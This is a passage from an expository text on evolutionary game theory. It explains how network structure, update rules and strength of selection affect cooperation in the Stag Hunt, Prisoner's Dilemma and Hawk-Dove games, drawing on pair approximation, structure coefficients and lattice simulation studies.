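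among a cooperator's neighbours: 1/(k − 1) + x(k − 2)/(k − 1)

among a defector's neighbours: x(k − 2)/(k − 1).

With four neighbours and an even split, two thirds of a cooperator's neighbours cooperate, but only one third of a defector's do.

*The Replicator Equation on Graphs* (Ohtsuki and Nowak, 2006) derives the same shares by pair approximation, which tracks neighbouring pairs of players and ignores larger patterns. Under weak selection, payoffs change x slowly while the clumping adjusts quickly, so the formulas stay accurate as x changes.

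### Who competes with whom

Under death–birth updating, the neighbours of a dead player compete for its site. Suppose one of them cooperates and another defects. Each has k − 1 neighbours besides the dead player. Among these, the cooperator has on average exactly one more cooperator than the defector has, since (k − 1) × 1/(k − 1) = 1.

In the donation game, the competing cooperator receives b more than the defector from its one extra cooperating neighbour, but pays a cost c for each of its k neighbours. It therefore scores more than the defector if b is greater than kc.

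Under pairwise comparison, a player compares its score with that of an adjacent player. A cooperator again has one more cooperator among its other neighbours than an adjacent defector has. But the defector also has the cooperator as a neighbour, which cancels this advantage, so the cooperator scores kc less than the defector, however large the benefit.

In the sample Stag Hunt (T = 0.6, S = −0.6) with four neighbours and an even split, the average scores are as follows.

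| Situation | Cooperator's score | Defector's score |
|---|---|---|
| Competing for a dead defector's site | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Competing for a dead cooperator's site | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Comparing scores with each other | 0.8 | 1.2 |

The cooperator does better in both death–birth cases, although defection is risk-dominant in this game. Under pairwise comparison, the defector does better.

If each player has k neighbours and half the population cooperates, an adjacent cooperator and defector each have k/2 cooperating neighbours on average. Pairwise comparison therefore favours the same choice as in a well-mixed population, so the boundary in the Stag Hunt stays at T − S = 1 for every k.

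Under death–birth updating, the dead player is equally likely to be a cooperator or a defector. Over the two cases together, a competing cooperator meets k + 1 cooperators and k − 1 defectors, and a competing defector meets k − 1 cooperators and k + 1 defectors. The cooperator scores more if (k + 1) + (k − 1)S is greater than (k − 1)T, that is, if

T − S < (k + 1)/(k − 1).

With four neighbours, the boundary therefore moves from 1 to 5/3.

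### The replicator equation on graphs

Ohtsuki and Nowak worked out how the share of cooperators changes at every value of x, not only at an even split. Under weak selection, it follows the replicator equation of a well-mixed population that plays an adjusted game, with S + Δ in place of S and T − Δ in place of T. The adjustment is

pairwise comparison: Δ = (1 + S − T) / (k − 2)

death–birth updating: Δ = (k + 1 + S − T) / [(k + 1)(k − 2)].

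Under imitation updating, where a player may keep its own choice, Δ = (k + 3 + 3S − 3T) / [(k + 3)(k − 2)].

The derivation assumes an infinite network without short loops, in which everyone has the same number of neighbours, k, and k is at least three. As k grows, the adjustment Δ shrinks towards zero and the population behaves like a well-mixed one. For a given rule and k, Δ depends on the game only through T − S, so it is the same for a Stag Hunt and a Hawk-Dove game with the same T − S.

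For the three sample games with four neighbours, the adjustments are:

| Sample game | Rule | Δ | Adjusted T | Adjusted S | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | death–birth | 0.38 | 0.22 | −0.22 | tipping point falls from 0.6 to 0.22 |
| Stag Hunt | pairwise comparison | −0.1 | 0.7 | −0.7 | tipping point rises to 0.7 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | death–birth | 0.32 | 1.08 | −0.08 | all D |
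| Prisoner's Dilemma | pairwise comparison | −0.4 | 1.8 | −0.8 | all D |
| Hawk-Dove | death–birth | 0.4 | 1 | 0.8 | share of C rises from 0.5 to 1 |
| Hawk-Dove | pairwise comparison | 0 | 1.4 | 0.4 | share of C stays at 0.5 |

Under death–birth updating, the Stag Hunt reaches full cooperation by a wide margin when the population starts with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors. The Hawk-Dove game only just reaches it. Its adjusted T is exactly 1, so the cooperators' advantage shrinks to zero as the last defectors disappear. With a slightly higher T, some defectors would survive.

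In Snowdrift, a version of Hawk-Dove, the conditions for full cooperation depend on the updating rule. Let b be the benefit of getting home and c the cost of shovelling, which two shovellers share. With four neighbours, everyone ends up shovelling if b/c is above 1.7 under death–birth updating, or above 2.5 under pairwise comparison. Cooperators die out under pairwise comparison if b/c is below 7/6, whereas some would survive in a well-mixed population whenever b is greater than c.

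The adjustment can also turn a Prisoner's Dilemma into a different game. Ohtsuki and Nowak give two examples with three neighbours and death–birth updating. With payoffs R = 5, S = 0, T = 8 and P = 1, the population settles at half cooperators and half defectors, as in a Hawk-Dove game. With R = 15, S = 0, T = 16 and P = 8, the population has a tipping point at 5/7 cooperators, as in a Stag Hunt.

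### How much of each square reaches full cooperation

An evenly split population reaches full cooperation if, in the adjusted game, cooperators earn more than defectors both at x = 1/2 and when nearly everyone cooperates. The payoff difference is linear in x, so cooperators then also earn more at every share in between. With four neighbours and death–birth updating, cooperators earn more at x = 1/2 if T − S < 5/3. They earn more near full cooperation if the adjusted T is below 1, which means 11T − S < 15.

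- In the Stag Hunt square, 11T − S is never above 12, so only the condition at x = 1/2 matters. It fails in a corner triangle with two sides of length 1/3, which has an area of 1/18. The remaining 94 per cent of the square reaches full cooperation.
- In the Hawk-Dove square, full cooperation requires T to be below (15 + S)/11. This leaves a strip along the left edge with an average width of 4.5/11, or 41 per cent of the square.
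- In the Prisoner's Dilemma square, both conditions matter. Where S is above −1/3, 11T − S < 15 is the stricter one and leaves an area of 0.116. Where S is lower, T − S < 5/3 is stricter and leaves 0.056. Together they make 17 per cent of the square.

The same calculation for other rules and numbers of neighbours gives these percentages:

| Rule and number of neighbours | Stag Hunt | Prisoner's Dilemma | Hawk-Dove |
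|---|---|---|---|
| Well-mixed population | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Pairwise comparison, 4 | 50 | 0 | 17 |
| Imitation, 4 | 82 | 6 | 32 |
| Death–birth, 4 | 94 | 17 | 41 |
| Death–birth, 8 | 74 | 3 | 15 |

The Stag Hunt leads in every row because Δ only has to bring its tipping point below the starting share of cooperators. In the other two games, Δ must exceed the temptation to defect, T − 1.

Death–birth updating with four neighbours makes the adjusted S positive in 41 per cent of the Stag Hunt square, which also removes the fear of exploitation. The game then behaves like Harmony, and cooperation spreads from any starting share of cooperators. Under the same rule, 48 per cent of the Prisoner's Dilemma square still behaves like a Prisoner's Dilemma, 20 per cent like Hawk-Dove, 20 per cent like a Stag Hunt and 12 per cent like Harmony.

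Pairwise comparison does not help cooperators in this way. With four neighbours, a sixth of the Stag Hunt square behaves like Harmony, but another sixth behaves like a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which cooperators die out even when they start as a large majority.

### The benefit–cost rule and the structure coefficient

Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, made the death–birth result for the donation game widely known. Selection favours cooperation if

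b/c > k.

Under imitation updating, selection favours cooperation when the benefit-to-cost ratio b/c exceeds k + 2, where k is the number of neighbours. Under death–birth updating the threshold is k, so in the sample Prisoner's Dilemma, where b/c = 3.5, selection favours cooperation with three neighbours and defection with four.

The rule covers only the line S + T = 1 on the payoff plane. Corina Tarnita and colleagues generalised it to all games with two choices in 2009. They assumed weak selection and added mutation, meaning that a player occasionally picks a choice at random. Under mild conditions, cooperators are then more common than defectors on average if

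σR + S > T + σP,

or, with scaled payoffs, T − S < σ. The number σ is the structure coefficient. According to *Evaluating the structure-coefficient theorem of evolutionary game theory* (2020), it depends on the population structure, the update rule and the mutation probability, but not on the payoffs. A value of 1 leaves risk dominance in charge. A higher value gives more weight to what players earn against their own kind.

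For large networks with k neighbours each, σ is 1 under pairwise comparison and (k + 1)/(k − 1) under death–birth updating, which is the boundary found above by counting neighbours. In the donation game, the condition becomes b/c > (σ + 1)/(σ − 1), or b/c > k under death–birth updating.

In a finite population the boundary shifts slightly. *Properties of interaction networks, structure coefficients, and benefit-to-cost ratios* (2018) gives σ = [(k + 1)N − 4k] / [(k − 1)N] for N players. With 100 players and four neighbours each, σ is 1.61, compared with 1.67 in a very large population, and the benefit has to exceed 4.26 times the cost.

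Having few neighbours is not enough to raise σ. *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* reports that σ is exactly 1 on a star under death–birth updating, even though most players there have a single neighbour. For networks in general, mathematicians calculate σ using coalescent theory, which traces choices back to a common source. *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (2016) calculates it for 1.3 million random networks. The method is exact, but for N players it needs a matrix with N² rows and N² columns. According to Wang and colleagues, the matrix for about 1,000 players exceeds the memory of a personal laptop, and the largest population in the literature has about 5,000 players.

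The structure coefficient shows which choice is more common, but a majority of cooperators can fall well short of full cooperation. In a Hawk-Dove game with T = 1.6 and S = 0.2, on a network where each player has four neighbours and updating is death–birth, T − S is 1.4. This is below 5/3, so cooperators are in the majority, but the adjusted T is 1.24 and the population settles at 70 per cent cooperators. In a Stag Hunt, the same inequality determines whether an evenly split population ends in full cooperation.

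### How weak is weak selection?

A finite population without mutation always ends up uniform, because sooner or later one choice dies out by chance. If the strength of selection w is much smaller than 1/N, where N is the population size, a lone cooperator takes over with a probability close to 1/N, the value it would have if payoffs had no effect. "Selection favours cooperation" then means only that the probability is a little above 1/N.

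For a lone cooperator in a large Stag Hunt population, this requires the adjusted tipping point to be below one third, a condition that Nowak and others found for well-mixed populations in 2004. The condition is stricter than for an even start because cooperators must first spread while they are rare and earn less than defectors. It holds in 25 per cent of the Stag Hunt square when the population is well mixed, and in 80 per cent under death–birth updating with four neighbours. The sample Stag Hunt meets the condition, with an adjusted tipping point of 0.22.

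If w is much larger than 1/N but still much smaller than 1, the payoffs outweigh chance and the share of cooperators follows a predictable path. *The replicator equation in stochastic spatial evolutionary games* (Chen, 2020) proved this for death–birth updating. In the limit of large populations, the shares follow a replicator equation with extra terms like those Ohtsuki and Nowak found, and the remaining fluctuations are small and normally distributed.

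Chen's proof allows networks with loops, and it covers many networks on which players have different numbers of neighbours. Ohtsuki and Nowak had conjectured that their equation extends to such networks if the average number of neighbours replaces k. Chen confirmed that a replicator equation applies, but its constants depend on the network in a more complicated way, and it remains unclear how the average number of neighbours would enter the equation.

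### Moving fronts in the Stag Hunt

The replicator equation on graphs tracks a single share for the whole population. On a lattice, however, one region may consist mostly of cooperators and another mostly of defectors. Random copying blurs the border between them in the way that diffusion blurs the border between two liquids. Adding the effect of payoffs gives an equation for the local share x at position z along a line across the border:

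∂x/∂t = g ∂²x/∂z² + a x(1 − x)(x − m).

Here g measures how fast copying spreads choices, m is the adjusted tipping point, and a is proportional to 1 − S − T, which is positive in every Stag Hunt.

Suppose that a front of fixed shape moves from the cooperators' side into the defectors' side at speed v. Multiplying the equation by the slope of the front and adding up over the whole line makes the diffusion term vanish, and what remains is

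v × (total of the squared slope) = a ∫₀¹ x(1 − x)(x − m) dx = a(1 − 2m)/12.

The total of the squared slope is positive, so the sign of v depends only on m. Cooperators advance if the tipping point is below one half and retreat if it is above. The equation also has an exact solution, in which the front has a thickness of about ℓ = √(2g/a) and moves at the speed

v = √(ag/2) × (1 − 2m).

Cooperators in the sample Stag Hunt would retreat if the tipping point were 0.6, as it is in a well-mixed population. With four neighbours and death–birth updating, the tipping point is 0.22, so they advance, nearly three times as fast as they would have retreated with the same a and g. This front stops only if m is exactly one half, whereas fronts between players who choose best replies stop moving in much of the Stag Hunt square.

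Durrett (2014), in *Spatial evolutionary games with small selection coefficients*, made this picture rigorous, building on earlier work with Ted Cox and Edwin Perkins. He showed that on infinite lattices in three or more dimensions, the local share of cooperators follows an equation of this type as w shrinks and the lattice is viewed over larger distances and longer times. He proved the following results for small enough w.

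- If the adjusted game is a Stag Hunt, cooperators take over if the tipping point is below one half, and defectors if it is above. Taking over means that any given block of sites eventually holds a single choice and keeps it. The winner no longer depends on the starting share.
- If the adjusted game is a Hawk-Dove game, both choices persist, with the share of cooperators close to the adjusted mixed share.
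- If the adjusted game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, defectors take over, and if it is Harmony, cooperators do.

Durrett calculates the adjustment from the probabilities that random walks on the lattice meet, rather than from pair approximation. On a cubic lattice, where each player has six neighbours, his formulas give the sample Stag Hunt a tipping point of about 0.35 under death–birth updating, compared with 0.39 from pair approximation. By both methods, cooperators take over when T − S is below 7/5, which is true of the sample game and of 82 per cent of the Stag Hunt square. The sample Prisoner's Dilemma ends in defection because its benefit–cost ratio is 3.5, below the required 6. The sample Hawk-Dove game settles at about 89 per cent cooperators.

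Durrett also treats birth–death updating, in which a player reproduces in proportion to its fitness and its offspring replaces a random neighbour. In Ohtsuki and Nowak's analysis, this rule has the same Δ as pairwise comparison. Durrett proved that the risk-dominant choice always wins a Stag Hunt under this rule. His Stag Hunt example, with payoffs R = 3, S = 0, T = 2 and P = 1, has T − S = 1 after scaling, so neither choice is favoured under birth–death updating. Under death–birth updating, cooperators take over.

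The theorem does not cover one- or two-dimensional lattices, where random copying alone makes neighbouring players agree over ever larger areas, leaving no stable mixture for the payoffs to act on. Wang and colleagues simulated death–birth updating on a 100 × 100 lattice with T = 1.7 and S = 0. At a selection strength of 0.01, one choice soon took over, much as it would under random copying, but at 0.1 both choices persisted.

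### How large a founding patch has to be

A patch of cooperators among defectors has a curved front, and curvature works against it, because each site on the edge has more defectors around it than a site on a straight front would. In three dimensions, diffusion pushes the edge of a ball of radius r inwards at the speed 2g/r, while the payoffs push it outwards at the speed v. The two balance at the critical radius

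r = 2g/v = 2ℓ / (1 − 2m).

Patches smaller than the critical radius shrink, and larger ones grow. In two dimensions, the same argument gives half this radius. The formula assumes the front is thin compared with the patch, so it is most accurate when m is close to one half. The critical radius grows without limit as m approaches one half, and above one half no patch of cooperators can grow.

For the sample Stag Hunt on a cubic lattice with death–birth updating, Durrett's constants give a front about 1/√w sites thick and a critical radius of about 6/√w sites. At w = 0.01 the critical radius is about 60 sites, and a ball of that radius contains roughly a million players. This founding group is large, but its size does not depend on population size, which is also true under noisy best reply.

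In this game, cooperation can spread on an evenly split lattice without a founding patch, because the local share of cooperators is already above the tipping point of 0.35 almost everywhere. If the starting share is much lower, cooperation spreads only once a large enough patch of cooperators forms by chance. An infinite lattice with a random start always contains such a patch somewhere, but on a finite lattice the cooperators may die out before one forms.

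In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Hawk-Dove, a front can leave full cooperation behind it only if Δ has turned the game into a Stag Hunt or Harmony. If the adjusted game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma, defectors earn more at every local share of cooperators, so only fronts of defectors advance. If it is still a Hawk-Dove game, a few defectors multiply in a cooperative region, and a few cooperators multiply in a region of defectors. Fronts then spread through both kinds of region and leave the mixed share behind them. Neither kind of invader needs a minimum number to start, so even a large block of pure cooperators lasts only until a few defectors enter it.

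## Computer simulations in which players stay in place

The formulas for players who copy their neighbours hold only when payoffs have a slight effect on copying. Computer simulations can also handle strong effects, but each run covers a single game, rule and lattice. For more than a decade, researchers drew opposite conclusions from runs that differed in several of these at once.

### Nowak and May's cooperators

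In 1992, Nowak and May simulated games on the border between the Prisoner's Dilemma and Hawk-Dove, with S equal to 0 and T between 1 and 2. Each player faced its eight neighbours and itself, and then all players applied copy-the-best simultaneously.

Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm (2024) rebuild the model in their textbook chapter *Spatial chaos in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. With T = 1.85 and 90 per cent cooperators at the start, the share of cooperators eventually fluctuates around 32 per cent, while clusters of cooperators and defectors grow, collide and break up. Most other starting conditions lead to the same share. A single defector in the middle of a lattice of cooperators produces symmetrical, constantly changing patterns.

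The scores at the edge of a cluster explain why neither side wins. Along a straight front, a cooperator plays six cooperators, counting itself, and scores 6. The defector opposite plays three and scores 3T, so it switches to cooperation if T is below 2. At the corner of a block of defectors, the corner player meets five cooperators and scores 5T. The cooperator diagonally opposite has a neighbor that meets only cooperators and scores 9, so it switches to defection if 5T is above 9, or T is above 1.8. When T is between 1.8 and 2, cooperators therefore advance along straight edges while defectors advance at corners.

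### The quarrel over simultaneous updating

Huberman and Glance objected in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations* (1993) that people and animals rarely act in unison. They repeated one of Nowak and May's runs, with a single defector in the centre of a 99 × 99 lattice, but let players revise their strategies one at a time. Within about a hundred generations everyone was defecting. The same happened whenever the starting pattern contained at least one defector.

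At T = 1.85, cooperators advance along a straight front only if defectors beside it switch together. If one switches first, the defectors on either side of it have four cooperating neighbours instead of three and score 4 × 1.85 = 7.4. The highest-scoring cooperator next to the new cooperator scores only 7, so the new cooperator switches back at its next revision. Cooperators therefore no longer gain ground along straight edges, while defectors still gain it at corners.

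Huberman and Glance also tried asynchronous players who respond to out-of-date scores. The longer the delay, the more cooperation survived. Nowak, May and Sebastian Bonhoeffer replied in 1994 that space helps cooperators in a variety of settings, including some without simultaneous updating.

*Robustness and fragility*, another chapter of the same textbook, tests whether the result at T = 1.85 holds under four changes, made one at a time, on an 81 × 81 lattice.

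| Change | Cooperators in the long run |
|---|---|
| None | about 32 per cent |
| Players choose at random 4 per cent of the time | about 15 per cent |
| Players choose at random 5 per cent of the time | about 3 per cent |
| Players do not play against themselves | none, or a few small clusters |
| Players revise one after another | none |
| P = 0.1 instead of 0 | none, or a few small clusters |

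Random choices alone account for 2.5 of the 3 percentage points in the third row. The small clusters disappear if players make occasional mistakes. The change to P turns the borderline game into a true Prisoner's Dilemma. It also raises the score of a defector beside a straight front from 5.55 to 6.15, just above the cooperator's 6, which stops the cooperators' advance.

Cooperation is much more robust at lower T. With T = 1.3, all four changes together, plus 5 per cent random choices, still leave more than half of the players cooperating, even from a start with 25 per cent cooperators. If players revise one at a time in this game, a player who switches to cooperation just ahead of a straight front of cooperators keeps that choice, because the cooperator behind it scores 6 and the defector next to it scores 4 × 1.3 + 4 × 0.1 = 5.6.

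### Opposite results for Hawk-Dove

Timothy Killingback and Michael Doebeli put Hawk-Dove on a lattice in 1996 and found fewer hawks, and therefore more cooperation, than in a well-mixed population. In 2004 Christoph Hauert and Doebeli reported the reverse. They studied the line S + T = 2, where the share of cooperators in a well-mixed population is 2 − T. The share on the lattice was slightly higher than this at low T and lower at medium and high T, and cooperators died out near T = 2. The result was surprising because a well-mixed population always keeps some cooperators in Hawk-Dove and none in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

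Hauert explains the mechanism in EvoLudo, his online collection of tutorials, with simulations that start from a broad stripe of cooperators between defectors. In both games, the stripe's straight edges hold against defectors at first, and cooperators push outwards. Because they advance unevenly, the edges become ragged and defectors get in.

- In the Prisoner's Dilemma, compact clumps of cooperators break away and wander among the defectors. A clump that grows often divides in two, and one that shrinks usually dies out.
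- In Hawk-Dove, cooperators grow branches into the defectors' territory, and even single cooperators can survive there. Defectors meanwhile reduce the stripe to a thin skeleton. Each player does best by differing from its neighbours, which favours threads over clumps.

Hauert and Doebeli concluded that Hawk-Dove payoffs keep cooperators from forming large clusters. In their review, Roca and colleagues object that this explanation requires a jump in how clusters behave at S = 0, where the Prisoner's Dilemma turns into Hawk-Dove. They expect no such jump, because neither the payoffs nor the equilibria change abruptly there.

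Roca and colleagues trace the contradiction to the update rule. Nowak and May used copy-the-best, as did Killingback and Doebeli, while Hauert and Doebeli used a version of proportional imitation in which all the neighbours compete for the site at once. When Roca and colleagues ran both games under both rules on the 8-neighbour lattice, the two games responded alike. The lattice helped cooperators up to T of about 1.7 under copy-the-best, but only up to about 1.15 under proportional imitation.

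In 2005 Marko Sysi-Aho and colleagues simulated the same Hawk-Dove games as Hauert and Doebeli, but with best reply instead of imitation. The lattice raised cooperation roughly where it had lowered it under imitation, and vice versa. In *Spatial effects in social dilemmas* (2006), Hauert extended the comparison to groups of up to nine players who share a common good. He found that space helps cooperators in Prisoner's Dilemma-type games, though only over a limited range, and often harms them in Hawk-Dove-type games. The size of the effects depended strongly on the update rule.

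### A map of the whole plane

Roca and colleagues simulated the whole payoff plane in the same way for every combination of rule and network, to separate the effects of game, rule and network. They sampled the plane's four squares in steps of 0.05, which gives 41 × 41 = 1,681 games. For each game they ran 100 simulations with 10,000 players, half of them cooperators placed at random. Each simulation lasted 10,000 steps, and they averaged the share of cooperators over the last 1,000. Players on the lattices had four, six or eight neighbours, and players in the comparison networks had the same number of neighbours linked at random.

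Researchers disagreed about how long to run the simulations. Hauert surveyed the same games in 2002 and concluded that space often helps cooperators in the Prisoner's Dilemma, almost regardless of the update rule. He stopped his simulations after 48 steps on a lattice of 51 × 51 players, so that no influence could travel around the whole lattice. Roca and colleagues found that populations of this size need well over 1,000 steps to settle. A Stag Hunt near the boundary between the two outcomes takes especially long, because a few clusters of cooperators have to grow until they fill the lattice.

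For a half-and-half start on the 8-neighbour lattice, their results compare with those of a well-mixed population as follows.

| Update rule | Stag Hunt | Prisoner's Dilemma | Hawk-Dove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy-the-best | almost full cooperation | notably more cooperation | notably more cooperation |
| Proportional imitation | much more cooperation | almost no change | somewhat less cooperation |
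| Moran rule | slightly more cooperation | almost no change | almost no change |
| Fermi rule, β = 10 | much more cooperation | almost no change | somewhat less cooperation |
| Best reply | almost no change | no change | almost no change on average |

The Stag Hunt is the only game that gains under all the imitation rules in the table. The Prisoner's Dilemma gains notably only under copy-the-best. Letting all neighbours compete at once, as Hauert and Doebeli did, changes the results for proportional imitation only slightly.

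The gain in the Stag Hunt is small under the Moran rule. A player picks itself or a neighbour, with probability proportional to score after adding a constant that prevents negative values, and adopts that player's choice. In the sample Stag Hunt (T = 0.6, S = −0.6) with eight neighbours, the constant is 4.8. A defector beside a straight front then switches in 41 per cent of its revisions, and the cooperator opposite switches in 24 per cent. Under copy-the-best, that defector always switches and the cooperator never does. Under the Moran rule, players often copy someone who did worse, so differences in payoff have much less influence on where clusters grow.

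Whether players updated simultaneously or one at a time made little difference across the plane. Under proportional imitation, the outcome and even the course of the runs were virtually the same. Under copy-the-best, the results differed mainly for Hawk-Dove games with S below about 0.3 and T above 5/3, a region that includes Huberman and Glance's game.

### A lone defector and a straight front

Under copy-the-best, two small calculations account for much of the map. They assume the 8-neighbour lattice and players who do not play against themselves.

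Suppose first that everyone cooperates except one player. That defector scores 8T. Its neighbours each face seven cooperators and one defector and score 7 + S, and the players one step further out score 8. The neighbours see both the defector and the outer cooperators, so they switch to defection if 8T is above 8, that is, if T is above 1. The defector sees only its neighbours, so it switches to cooperation if 7 + S is above 8T.

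Now suppose that cooperators fill one side of a straight line and defectors the other. A cooperator beside the line has five cooperating neighbours and scores 5 + 3S. The defector opposite has three and scores 3T. The defector switches if 5 + 3S is above 3T, which means

T − S < 5/3.

If T − S is above 5/3, the front stops. It does not move backwards, because each cooperator beside it has a cooperating neighbour in the row behind that scores 8, while the defectors at the front score 3T, which is at most 6 in these squares. But on ragged edges some defectors have more than three cooperating neighbours, and defection does spread there. Roca and colleagues found that, from a random start, the line T − S = 5/3 was the most important boundary between full cooperation and full defection.

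| Sample game | Lone defector against its neighbours | Defector against cooperator at a straight front | Part of the square where cooperators advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt (T = 0.6, S = −0.6) | 4.8 against 6.4 | 1.8 against 3.2 | 94 per cent |
| Prisoner's Dilemma (T = 1.4, S = −0.4) | 11.2 against 6.6 | 4.2 against 3.8 | 22 per cent |
| Hawk-Dove (T = 1.4, S = 0.4) | 11.2 against 7.4 | 4.2 against 6.2 | 94 per cent |

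The line T − S = 5/3 is also the boundary for death–birth updating with four neighbours, so the Stag Hunt figure is again 94 per cent. The line cuts off a corner triangle of the same size in Hawk-Dove as in the Stag Hunt. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the games with T − S below 5/3 fill a triangle with two sides of length 2/3 and an area of 2/9.

Fronts of cooperators thus advance over equally large parts of the Stag Hunt and Hawk-Dove squares, but what happens behind them differs. In the sample Stag Hunt, a lone defector switches to cooperation at the next step, as it does in 81 per cent of the Stag Hunt square. In the rest of the square, the defector keeps defecting but none of its neighbours copy it, so the population remains at full cooperation apart from a few stray defectors.

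In the sample Hawk-Dove game, the lone defector's eight neighbours copy it and form a block of nine defectors. The four corner players score 7 and have a neighbouring cooperator that scores 7.4, so they switch back, which leaves a cross of five defectors. The four arms of the cross then switch back for the same reason, which leaves a single defector. This three-step cycle repeats indefinitely.

In the sample Prisoner's Dilemma, the defector also grows into a block of nine. The corner players again score 7, but the highest-scoring cooperator next to them scores only 6.6, so the block stays the same. If players occasionally defect by mistake, these blocks accumulate, whereas in the Stag Hunt each such defector disappears. Above T = 1.6, a corner defector scores more than 8 and the block keeps growing into the cooperators around it.

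These comparisons also show why the results change abruptly at particular payoffs. On the border S = 0, a defector with five cooperating neighbours and a cooperator with seven both score 7 when T is exactly 1.4. Roca and colleagues found an isolated jump in the share of cooperators at that value, with different results at 1.3999 and 1.4001. A slightly lower T therefore does not always bring as much cooperation.

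On the triangular lattice, where each player has six neighbours, a cooperator at a straight front between cooperators and defectors scores 4 + 2S and a defector scores 2T, so cooperators advance if T − S < 2. This condition holds throughout the Stag Hunt and Hawk-Dove squares and in half of the Prisoner's Dilemma square. With four neighbours the condition is T − S < 3, which every game in the four squares meets. But cooperators do no better on the 4-neighbour lattice than on a random network where each player has four neighbours, so straight fronts cannot decide the outcome there.

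### Why clusters help in one game and not the others

Under proportional imitation, players copy neighbours with some probability and the fronts between cooperators and defectors are ragged, so no single arrangement of players determines the result. Roca and colleagues explain their results for this rule by the share of cooperators among a player's neighbours. Averaged over all players, this local share equals the share in the whole population, but it varies from player to player, and copying can change strategies only where cooperators and defectors meet.

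Take a place on the edge of a cluster where seven of every ten neighbours cooperate, and suppose that a cooperator and a defector there both have this share around them. With eight neighbours, their average scores in the sample games are:

| Sample game | Cooperator | Defector |
|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 4.16 | 3.36 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 4.64 | 7.84 |
| Hawk-Dove | 6.56 | 7.84 |

In the Stag Hunt, cooperators do better than defectors when more than 60 per cent of the players they meet cooperate. A cooperator with 70 per cent cooperating neighbours is above this tipping point, so nearby defectors copy it. If a random half of the players start as cooperators, 36 per cent of players have at least five cooperators among their eight neighbours, also above the tipping point. Cooperators with few cooperating neighbours soon disappear, while the others start clusters that can grow over the whole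 lattice. In a well-mixed population with the same start, everyone would meet 50 per cent cooperators and end up defecting.

Roca and colleagues simulated a slightly harder game, with T = 0.65, S = −0.65 and a tipping point of 65 per cent cooperators. When half the players cooperated at the start, compact clusters of cooperators formed within the first steps and eventually took over the lattice. Under copy-the-best, the game reached full cooperation even when only a third of the players cooperated at the start, and it did so much faster because the edges of the clusters advanced at every step.

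In Hawk-Dove, defectors do better where 70 per cent of players cooperate, so cooperators there switch to defecting until the local share of cooperators falls back to about 50 per cent, the sample game's mixed equilibrium. This breaks up clusters soon after they begin to form. The share settles near 50 per cent at the clusters' edges, but players further from cooperators have fewer cooperating neighbours, so the overall share is below 50 per cent. This loss of cooperation is smaller than the gain in the Stag Hunt because the clusters break up so early.

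The Prisoner's Dilemma has no tipping point or resting point. In the sample game, a defector scores 3.2 more than a cooperator with the same neighbourhood, whatever the local share of cooperators. Cooperators can therefore gain from space only if they have more cooperating neighbours than the defectors who compare scores with them. Along a straight front, cooperators have five cooperating neighbours and defectors have three. Under copy-the-best, stretches of the front stay straight long enough for cooperators to benefit, but under proportional imitation the front soon becomes ragged.

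### Clustering and random networks

Under proportional imitation, a random network with eight neighbours per player hardly helped cooperators in the Stag Hunt, while the lattice helped them more, so having few partners cannot be all that matters. The influence of random networks faded as the number of neighbours grew, whereas that of lattices increased from four neighbours to six and eight. The 4-neighbour lattice, which has no clustering, gave almost the same results as a random network, and the other two lattices gave much more cooperation.

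Clustering helps cooperation spread because a defector who switches to cooperation shares neighbours with the cooperator it copied. On the 8-neighbour lattice, the two players share two or four neighbours, who are likely to cooperate as well, so the new cooperator immediately has a high local share of cooperators and can convert others. On a random network or the 4-neighbour lattice, the two players have no neighbours in common, and the new cooperator may be among defectors.

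This settles another disagreement, over whether spatial arrangement matters. Michael Cohen, Rick Riolo and Robert Axelrod reported in 2001 that random networks sustain cooperation as well as lattices do, and concluded that spatial arrangement is unimportant. They used the 4-neighbour lattice, whereas later studies that found clustering to be essential used eight neighbours.

A lattice can have a small advantage over a random network even without clustering. Roca and colleagues saw slightly stronger effects on the 4-neighbour lattice than on random networks. According to *Seasonal payoff variations and the evolution of cooperation in social dilemmas*, full cooperation takes up a larger part of the Stag Hunt square on that lattice than on a random network where each player has four neighbours, whether the payoffs stayed the same or alternated with those of a Harmony game (T = 0.9, S = 0.1).

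Randomly rewiring one per cent of the links on an 8-neighbour lattice, which creates shortcuts across it, hardly changed the outcome in any of the games. Clustering remained high, and the shortcuts helped clusters spread, so populations settled sooner. But high clustering alone does not guarantee the benefit, because the triangles of linked players have to overlap all the way across the network. Roca and colleagues note that if a network consists of tight groups with only a few links between them, cooperation cannot pass easily from one group to the next and behaves much as it does on the 4-neighbour lattice.

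The Stag Hunt's advantage on lattices does not carry over to networks in which some players have far more neighbours than others. In work that Francisco Santos and colleagues began, these hubs raised cooperation mostly in Hawk-Dove. A hub gets a higher total payoff than its neighbours because it plays more often. Its neighbours therefore copy it, which lowers its payoff if it defects and raises it if it cooperates, so hubs tend to end up as cooperators. The Stag Hunt benefits less because a cooperator gains from every additional neighbour, whatever that neighbour does, only if S is above 0, as it is in Hawk-Dove but not in the Stag Hunt. Under copy-the-best, hubs even lower cooperation in the Stag Hunt.

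### Strength of selection and the starting share

Under the Fermi rule, scores matter less as β falls. At β = 10, results on the 8-neighbour lattice are much the same as with proportional imitation. At β = 1, 0.1 and 0.01, the lattice has a steadily weaker effect, and the Stag Hunt no longer stands out from the other games. A Stag Hunt and a Hawk-Dove game with the same T − S then gain or lose cooperation alike, as the weak-selection formulas for pairwise comparison predict.

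When β is low, copying is almost random, with only a slight bias towards the player with the higher payoff. A successful cluster's influence then spreads thinly through the population instead of making the cluster grow, so the strong differences in local share that help cooperators never build up. The strong effects in the map require players to respond to payoffs reliably enough for successful clusters to grow.

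Under proportional imitation, the outcome of a Stag Hunt still depends on how many players cooperate at the start. Roca and colleagues simulated the range of games with initial cooperator shares of one third, one half and two thirds. The boundary between full cooperation and full defection moved with the initial share, as it does in a well-mixed population, but the lattice produced more cooperation than a well-mixed population in all three cases. Under best reply, the lattice instead reduced cooperation when most players cooperated at the start.

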